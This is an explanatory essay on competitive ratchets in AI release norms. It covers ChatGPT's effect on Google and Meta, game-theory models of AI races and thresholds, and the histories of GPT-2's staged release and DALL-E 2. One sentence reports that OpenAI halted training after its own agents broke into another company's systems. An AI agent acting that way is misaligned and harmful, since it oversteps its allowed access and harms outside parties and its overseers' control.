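# Competitive ratchets in AI releases: when one company's launch sets the minimum for its rivals

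## What a competitive ratchet is and how to recognise one

A competitive ratchet in AI releases is a change that one company starts, its rivals match, and nobody easily reverses. For example, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained more than a million users in five days. Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had given the public only limited access to it. At a staff meeting that December, Slashdot reported, Google's leaders defended this caution, saying a mistake would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, held strategy meetings and the company issued a "code red", as Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. By late January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023),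 Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and Meta employees were writing memos asking for faster approvals there too.

The name comes from the toothed wheel that turns one way and catches if someone pushes it back. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman applied the idea to British public spending in 1961, arguing that it rose in crises like a ratchet. A change in AI is a competitive ratchet if one developer's release starts it, rivals match it, and it remains after its first cause has gone. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If Google had gone back to its longer reviews once the alarm over ChatGPT died down, the change would have been only a temporary rush. A ratchet can also move towards strictness, and a company may have started one if it adds a protection and its rivals add it too.

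### How companies release and restrict models

Most people first use a model through a *general release*, which opens it to anyone who signs up or pays. In a *restricted release*, the developer gives the model only to organisations it has vetted, without promising a date for public release. In a *staged release*, the developer expands access or releases larger versions in steps while watching for harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose a restricted release in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company tied wider use to progress on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs. Less than three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases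 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described a public version, Fable 5, with limits on hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5, with some of those limits lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Some developers release models with *open weights*, which means anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), run the model on their own machines and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) credits open weights with benefits such as cheaper research and versions for neglected languages, but warns that users can remove the safeguards far more easily than in a closed model. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or harm, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who has access.

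Two kinds of document record what a company has done and what it intends to do. A *system card* (some companies say model card) accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview includes cybersecurity tests, a long assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and an assessment of its welfare. A *safety framework* is a set of published rules that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

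*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond some baseline, and the choice of baseline can itself move a norm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help people attack computer networks. A second such model looks dangerous compared with last year's models but seems to add almost no risk compared with the rival's, which gives the second company an argument for dropping its own protections. Williams and colleagues object that the least responsible developer then sets the baseline for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an airline being allowed weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases also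 compound. By simple arithmetic, ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% over the one before leave it 63% higher.

### Three kinds of floor

Release norms are the expectations developers share about who gets a model, what testing comes first and what limits apply. Customers have expectations too, mostly about what a product should be able to do. When a launch changes either, it sets a new floor, meaning the least that customers will now expect or the least care that developers now treat as normal.

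ChatGPT put pressure on three floors at once. The first was what a product can do. A former Google research director said ChatGPT had shown what a compelling new search experience could look like, and Google planned more than 20 new products and a search engine with chatbot features for 2023, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. The second was what a product is allowed to do. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, to a tepid response. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a forum covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer that BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe. It changed the subject when a user asked about religion, whereas ChatGPT would discuss the concept of falsehoods in the Quran. The green lane concerned the third floor, how much testing comes before release.

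The minimum for capability usually rises, while a loosening ratchet lowers the minimums for limits and testing. One can change without the other; Google, for example, could have put a chatbot into search and kept its old reviews. They are connected because reviews delay a release, and the rival has the customers to itself during the delay.

### Ordinary races and parallel development

In an ordinary race, companies hurry because their rivals do, and they could slow down if their rivals did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this kind of behaviour. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development partly by looking at their opponent's previous move, so their conduct could in principle improve when the opponent's did. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more readily.

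Many people inside the companies seem to believe that this is their situation. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated. The signatories said that no company could risk slowing down alone, but they assume that all the companies could do so together. A ratchet is whatever would remain in place after such an agreement removed the pressure.

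Parallel development is harder to rule out. Several companies may independently release similar products at about the same time, which can make the first launch look like the cause of the others. This is partly true of Google. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the technology under ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, and a former Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. Google would probably have released a chatbot anyway, so the shorter reviews are better evidence that it was responding to ChatGPT.

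### Four questions for judging a case

Competition does not invariably reduce safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the sensible point that its effects have to be established in each setting. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the rival's change come after the release?
2. Do statements or internal documents name the release as the reason?
3. Would the change probably have happened anyway?
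4. Did anyone later reverse it, and if so, who, and did others follow?

The answers are less clear in a smaller episode. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shows users its whole chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models had shown only a summary. The company hid the rest to stop rivals from training on it, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By 7 February OpenAI was showing a fuller version in its o3-mini model, according to Jackson's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025).

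The order of events fits a competitive ratchet, but OpenAI's stated reason doesn't obviously fit. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes OpenAI as saying that users wanted to understand how the model reasons, while TechTalks attributed the change to competition from R1. Both could be true, since users may have wanted this more after seeing R1. OpenAI also kept the raw reasoning text hidden, so it only partly matched DeepSeek.

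Internal documents are generally better evidence than public statements, because a company has motives to misreport in both directions. It may say it was listening to its customers when it was reacting to a rival, or it may blame a rival for something it wanted to do anyway. For the third question, the most useful evidence is what the company was planning before the rival moved. The fourth question is as much about the industry as the company, because the floor does not move back if one developer restores an old rule and the others carry on without it.

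### Why a change may be hard to undo

Copies are the clearest obstacle to withdrawing a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight releases as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In April 2024, Microsoft published a model named WizardLM 2, realised that it had missed a required test for toxic output, and deleted the model within hours. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and posted it again elsewhere. Microsoft had no way to apply its testing rule to copies on other people's computers. Hosting sites can remove copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated ones. If a model runs only on its developer's servers,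 the developer can switch it off.

Users' habits are a weaker obstacle to withdrawing or restricting a product. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, after users had provoked it into racist posts, and Meta pulled Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days in November 2022. Neither was available long enough for people to come to rely on it. If a company withdraws a product that millions already rely on, or makes it refuse more often, it may lose users to a competitor, along with the feedback they provide. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. It is uncertain, though, how far habits keep the minimum from falling. LeCun's remark about BlenderBot is an executive's account of why his own company's product flopped, and safety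 is a more flattering explanation than quality.

Company policies should be the easiest thing to change back, because a company can in principle rewrite one in a day, though this also makes strict policies fragile. The changelog of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists several revisions between version 1.0 in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026. Google DeepMind added a line to its own safety framework in February 2025 that made its precautions depend partly on other developers', and removed it that September, according to Williams and colleagues. When a loosened policy stays loose, the reason is usually that tightening it first would put a company at a disadvantage.

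### The main positions

People who follow these releases disagree about which way ratchets turn. Some think they only loosen rules. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". Anthropic has long held that ratchets can also make rules stricter. It hoped its framework would push other companies to adopt similar ones, a process it calls a "race to the top". GovAI, a London research organisation, counts 11 companies that followed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but also worries that rivals will treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. A third view gives less weight to rivals' launches and more to technical progress and politics. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the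 Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI halted some of its training that summer because its own agents had broken into another company's systems, with no competitor's release involved. Others think that only law can reverse a ratchet. Tegmark argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Google DeepMind's deletion shows that a company can withdraw a loosening clause voluntarily, but one line in one framework is weak evidence against his view. It is also not clear that the companies want such laws. In Axios, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

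## Models of why one firm's release changes its rivals' choices, 2013 to 2026

Researchers have been building mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013, drawing on economists' earlier work on patent races. Most of these models explain why firms speed up when a rival does. To explain a ratchet, a model must also show why firms would not slow down again once the rival had, and only some do.

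### Racing to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which is 0 if it does not mind who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

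By cutting its safety a little, a team raises its chance of winning but also the chance that its victory ends in disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, this happens at a safety level of μ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is above 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the highest capability a team could have. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry that its own victory would end in disaster. A small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

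Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. For a highest capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is, and its safety level equals its lead over that rival divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. But more teams or more information can sometimes reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones skimp on safety, and when capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. When enmity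 and the range of capability are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The finding that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to states developing a dangerous military technology. They found public knowledge riskier only when a small lead makes victory very likely. Otherwise, public knowledge still increases the danger when rivals learn that they are close, but this is outweighed by the reduction when rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less.

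A product launch gives rivals this kind of knowledge, so it could make them more or less careful, depending on how far behind they turn out to be. But companies also keep making choices after a launch, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment or stop altogether. In one pattern of play, the leader races some distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. According to the survey of race models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because a firm cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down too. Secrecy may therefore reduce risk when firms choose only once, but increase it when they are trying to hold each other to a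 slower pace.

Recent work on the number of competitors is closer to the 2013 result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks. Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model race even though each expects that reaching AGI will leave it worse off.

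### When firms would be careful if others were

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three then at OpenAI, asked what would lead competing companies to take care together. They set out a simple game in which each of two companies is either careful or careless. With invented payoffs, it might look like this for one of them:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
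|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 5 | 2 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0, yet both would prefer 4 each to 2 each. If the 5 were a 3, each company would do best by matching its rival, since 4 beats 3 when the rival is careful and 2 still beats 0 when it is careless. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each company would be careful if it could be sure the other would be too.

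The payoffs determine how sure a company must be that its rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues compare the average payoffs from care and carelessness, weighted by the probability that the rival is careful. With the 3 in the table, care has the higher average payoff if that probability is above two-thirds. A release can therefore change a rival's conduct by changing its estimate of the probability, even if every payoff stays the same. If a company puts the probability at 80%, and a hurried launch by its rival lowers that estimate to 60%, carelessness becomes the better choice. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can reinforce itself in this way, as can trust.

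Companies that went back to being careful together would have no reason to cheat in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each of them would, and the return to caution would not last unless someone enforced it. Outside pressure can turn one game into the other. If customers leave a company that is careless while its rival is careful, that company's payoff may fall from 5 to 3. Askell and colleagues think liability, regulation and market pressure are the most likely reasons why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

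There is no settled view of which game-theory model fits AI companies. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the popular argument that nobody can stop because somebody else would carry on. Askell and colleagues point out that a prisoner's dilemma can become more like a stag hunt when the same companies meet repeatedly, since each can punish the other later. They also concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, which would weaken the case for racing. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

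### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled the release decisions of two identical firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a firm either releases its product, which reveals whether it is safe, or holds it back for testing. Testing never identifies a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for some of the harm and withdraws the product before the second period. The two products may share flaws because developers build their systems in similar ways, so a firm can learn about its own product from what happens to its rival's. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

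The first result depends on two quantities. One is the expected loss from releasing at once, which is the chance of harm times the firm's liability, minus the chance of safety times the profit. The other is the gain from being first, which is the chance that both products are safe, times the extra market share, times the weight the firm gives to the second period. Suppose tests are perfect, so the firm learns nothing from an early release that it could not have learned by waiting. Suppose also that each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, liability equals one period's profit, and both periods count equally. Releasing at once then costs a lone firm 4% of a period's profit on average.

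The outcome depends on how much of the market the pioneer keeps. If it keeps 70%, being first is worth about 7% of a period's profit, and both firms release early whatever they expect of each other. If it keeps 55%, being first is worth under 2%, and both wait. At 60% the gain is about 3.6%, too little to justify releasing alone. But two firms that release together split the market and therefore the loss, which comes to 2% each, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. If both release early, they earn less than if both had waited, and Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

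Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and that tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products. The pioneer again keeps 60% of the market. Under the paper's formulas, each firm expects 0.10 of a period's profit if both release at once and about 0.07 if both wait. If only one releases, the pioneer expects just 0.04, while the firm that waits expects 0.16 because it learns from the pioneer's release whether its own product is safe. So neither releases first, although both would gain by releasing together.

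Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", judging it by the two firms' joint profit. But if a catastrophe would do great harm to society and both periods count equally, everyone else is better off when both firms wait. The result also makes restraint harder to interpret, because a company that holds back after a rival's launch may be more cautious than the rival, or it may be waiting to see what problems the rival's customers find.

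Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, because cheap alternatives would reduce the advantage of being first. They may be right about that effect, but their model assumes that a firm can end the harm from a product by withdrawing it. This is untrue of open weights, so the model leaves out the policy's main drawback.

### From a race to a ratchet

A race does not by itself produce a ratchet. Armstrong and colleagues use "ratchet effect" to describe how teams keep reducing their safety little by little until none would gain by reducing it further. But in their model these reductions can be reversed. If five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' merge into two, the chance of disaster in the example above falls from 60% back to zero.

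A change can outlast its cause only if the same conditions allow two stable states, one strict and one loose. A state is stable if no firm would gain by being the only one to leave it. Which state the industry is in depends on its history. This happens in the 60% case of Choi and colleagues' model, and in a simplified version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which each player develops either safely or unsafely throughout. If unsafe development carries a 60% chance of losing everything, a player earns more by matching its opponent. Against a safe opponent, it earns 59 by being safe and about 49 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe opponent, it earns about 5 by being safe and 27 by being unsafe. Only the unsafe state is stable when the risk is below about 52%, and only the safe state is stable when it is above about 92%.

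These games have two players, so they cannot show how a change spreads through an industry. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. In a riot, a person's threshold is the number of people who have to join first. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would join the first, and the riot would end with one broken window. The two crowds are nearly identical, so Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does. Likewise, if every company in an industry has loosened its rules, several may have preferred not to.

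### An illustration with five firms

The numbers here are invented. Five firms, A to E, all start with strict release rules. Each of the first four stays strict only if enough of the other four firms are strict. E then loosens for reasons of its own, and the others reconsider:

| Firm, in order of loosening | Share of the other four it needs to be strict | Share still strict when it decides |
|---|---|---|
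| D | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| C | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| B | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| A | 1/4 | 0/4 |

All five firms are now loose. If E becomes strict again, A has the one strict rival it needs and follows. B then has two, C has three and D has four, so they become strict again too. The loosening spread through the whole industry but lasted only while E stayed loose.

If A's threshold rises from 1/4 to 2/4 and nothing else changes, E's loosening again leads all the others to loosen. But when E returns to being strict, none of them follows, because A and B each have one strict rival and need two, while C and D need even more. This is a ratchet, since the change remains after its original cause has gone. If E and A return together, B has its two strict rivals and follows, then C, then D. A has to act before its own condition is met, but it will not regret doing so once B has joined. A joint pause would be one way for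 companies to return together, although antitrust law may limit what they can agree to.

Loosening could also raise A's threshold. A company might be willing to stay strict alongside one strict rival, but want two strict rivals before it withdraws a product its customers have come to rely on. E's return would then not bring A back, even though A's original threshold was only 1/4.

Finally, suppose E releases its model as open weights. E cannot recall the copies, so if the others respond to what anyone can download, E counts as loose for good. D can then never again have the four strict rivals it needs. Without D and E, C can never have three, and without C, B can have at most one. That leaves A with no strict rivals, which is too few even for its original threshold of 1/4. A joint return by A, B, C and D would unravel in the same order. The looseness lasts because the copies are still available,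 and it would last even if every firm were eager to return. Its effect on rivals may still be temporary, because they might care more about E's next release than its last one, and an old model matters less as newer ones overtake it.

### What would have to be measured

To tell which of these cases describes the AI industry, researchers would need to know how many strict rivals each company requires before it becomes strict again. Watching the companies loosen would hardly help, because A loosens just after B if A's threshold is 1/4 and at the same time as B if it is 2/4. In practice, an unrelated delay of a few weeks could hide that difference.

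Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt something, then relating those thresholds to people's circumstances. He described a test by David Dozier using the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. The predictions were very good when the women's characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, but worse than those of ordinary methods when they explained less. Granovetter added that some of those characteristics may have resulted from adoption. Estimating AI companies' thresholds statistically in this way seems infeasible, because there are far fewer leading companies than there were women in those villages, and each new model changes the disadvantages of being strict.

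Partial returns would be more informative. When one company tightens a rule, researchers can record which others follow, in what order, and how many were already strict. They can also look for written thresholds, such as the line about other developers that Google DeepMind added to its safety framework and then removed. Internal documents might show which rivals a company watches and what it would count as a return.

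Researchers would also have to rule out companies responding separately to the same cause. Granovetter borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain. If companies loosen their rules because of an election or a change in what customers want, one company restoring its earlier rules would not lead the others to do the same.

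### Where the models fail

Real AI companies are unequal. Granovetter allowed for some people to have more influence than others. Suppose someone will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has joined. If 48 out of 100 people are rioting, that person stays out. But if 20 of the crowd are friends, 15 of them have joined, and each friend counts double, the weighted share is 52.5% and the person joins. A release by OpenAI might likewise count for more than one by a small company. Inequality can also change who takes risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states rather than companies, a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Choi and colleagues assume identical firms, but acknowledge that real ones differ in their approach to safety. They also leave out how much a firm spends on making its product safer.

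The models mostly treat reputation and regulation as fixed payoffs, though a release can change both. A scandal may make customers value a strict company more, and a new law may prohibit looser standards for every company. Askell and colleagues assume that each company knows what the other is doing and deliberately chooses to be careful or careless, and they list both assumptions as weaknesses. A company might neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals might not notice for months.

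Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a firm is either strict or loose. A company has many products and rules, and can tighten one while loosening another. A rival deciding whether to follow Anthropic, for example, would first have to choose whether to match Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5.

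## Staged release and how it ended, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but withheld most of the model. Developers had mostly released such models openly until then, so OpenAI was trying to set a stricter norm by example. In September 2022 the company opened its image generator to anyone who signed up, a month after a start-up had put a similar one online for anyone to download. The evidence that rivals forced OpenAI to do this is weaker than the order of events suggests.

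### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It therefore released only a 124-million-parameter version, about 8% of the full size, and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI knew some researchers could build their own copy. It hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

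OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of its stance. OpenAI justified the larger release partly on grounds of marginal risk, since many other groups could already train a model as capable. In August it released a 774-million-parameter version, and by then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November.

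Between releases, four outside research organisations studied the larger versions. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by the model. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI treated the small final increase of 0.19 as a reason to release the full model. But that increase was measured from the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier. Measured from the 355-million version, released in May, the increase was 0.84, so dividing a release into stages can make each stage look nearly harmless.

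Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate for everyday use.

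OpenAI also looked for people misusing the versions it had released. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how it monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, mostly in response to press coverage, but they showed little technical skill and there was no sign that anyone was building tools for it. Monitoring forums could not reveal much about states or sophisticated criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay had worked, that the model had never been very dangerous, or that people were misusing it in private.

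### Who followed OpenAI's example

Several developers copied the approach. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds AI models, kept some of its own models private. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that it was equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. This is a small example of a floor, since AI21 based the level it treated as acceptable on what others had already released.

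Researchers who replicated GPT-2 disagreed about whether to publish their versions. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Other developers had released larger models by November, but there is little sign that competition hurried the last stage of OpenAI's release. OpenAI said it was continuing with its original plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

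The episode therefore met the first two conditions for a tightening ratchet, since one developer started the practice and others matched it. It is harder to say whether the norm lasted, because a staged release is supposed to end. OpenAI's lessons were mostly about coordination. Before the announcement, it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar models, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how far their replications had got. Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to communicate more, since the effect of one developer's decision often depends on what the others do. They also found that each agreement to share a model privately took a long time to negotiate, and that every extra partner made a leak more likely.

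### GPT-3 and access through a company's servers

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its next language model, through an application programming interface (API) instead of releasing the weights. Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply. OpenAI could therefore monitor customers, limit how much they used the model and cut them off, which it could not do with GPT-2.

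Restricting access to a model did not necessarily mean testing it more before release. OpenAI gave GPT-3 to a limited group of vetted developers and companies while scholars were still examining its biases, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in the article that the release and the study of biases had happened in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models".

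Access through servers became the norm for the most powerful models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters generally stayed towards the open end, while large companies tended to keep bigger ones closed. This doesn't show that other companies were following OpenAI. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons to withhold parts of a system, and a company with an API can charge for every use, so companies may have kept restricting access without anyone's example.

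Openly released alternatives followed within about two years. EleutherAI, a decentralised group of researchers, published the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J along with their training data. It also used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models available through it. More than 1,000 researchers in a project called BigScience built BLOOM, a multilingual model. Meta made OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3, available for download. OpenAI still did not release GPT-3's weights. In early 2023, Solaiman thought it was unclear whether open releases would put pressure on the closed companies.

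### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

In April 2022, OpenAI began another staged release with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. This time it kept the model on its own servers and gradually changed who could use it and what they could do. The first users were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. About 25 outside researchers had been looking for flaws since February, according to The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022). They recommended blocking users from generating or uploading realistic faces because of the risk of harassment and exploitation. OpenAI let users generate faces but asked them not to share the results. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said removing the feature would have stopped the company from learning how to offer it safely.

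OpenAI also foresaw that the preview might encourage competitors. In its risk document, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the company warned that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in the technology by demonstrating its potential.

On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that early users had made more than 3 million images. The company's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, not counting any that went unflagged. Jang wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as its confidence grew.

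The same month, Google presented a rival model, Imagen, but declined to release its code or a public demo. People who compared the two models' images side by side preferred Imagen's, so inferior quality is unlikely to explain the decision. The team cited the risk of misuse on Google Research's *Imagen* page, along with the pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes in one of the datasets it had used. In early tests, Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google wanted further safeguards before any public release.

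### Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

Midjourney, a start-up, opened its image generator to the public in July, while OpenAI still had a waiting list. Its chief executive, David Holz, described its standard as "PG-13", whereas OpenAI told users to keep their images "G-rated". Users typed their requests on the chat service Discord, where Midjourney's server soon reached the limit of 2 million members. Some users made gory images and pictures of school shootings, and one reported finding child sexual abuse material in the public feed. Holz told The Washington Post that such incidents were rare for a service with millions of users, and the company added more filters.

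Another start-up, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion that August, also in stages. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers first and promised a public release soon. Just over a thousand researchers had access by the middle of the month, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Someone then leaked the weights, 12 days after the first hosted access by Solaiman's account. Users of the forum 4chan made nude images of celebrities with the leaked model, ActuIA reported. Stability AI's staged release had lasted less than two weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

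The public release of Stable Diffusion followed in late August. The model was small enough to run on a good home computer, which made it far easier to use without the developer's supervision than a language model the size of GPT-3. It came with a filter for offensive images, but users could switch it off. Its licence prohibited some uses, although the developer could not monitor what people did with the model on their own machines. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, criticised restrictions like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Some users soon made degrading images of the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

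### Did the rivals change OpenAI's rules?

OpenAI relaxed its rules both before and after its rivals' releases:

| Date in 2022 | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| May | Admits up to 1,000 people a week | Google withholds Imagen |
| 21 June | Lets users share realistic faces of invented people | |
| July | Opens a paid trial to about a million people, but rejects uploads of realistic faces | Midjourney opens to the public |
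| August | | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, first to researchers and then to everyone |
| 19 September | Lets users upload and edit realistic faces | |
| 28 September | Ends the waiting list | |

The September changes came about four and five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. But OpenAI was already loosening its rules on faces in June, before it had to compete with the two start-ups, neither of which had yet opened its model to the public. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* attributed the June change to two new safety measures.

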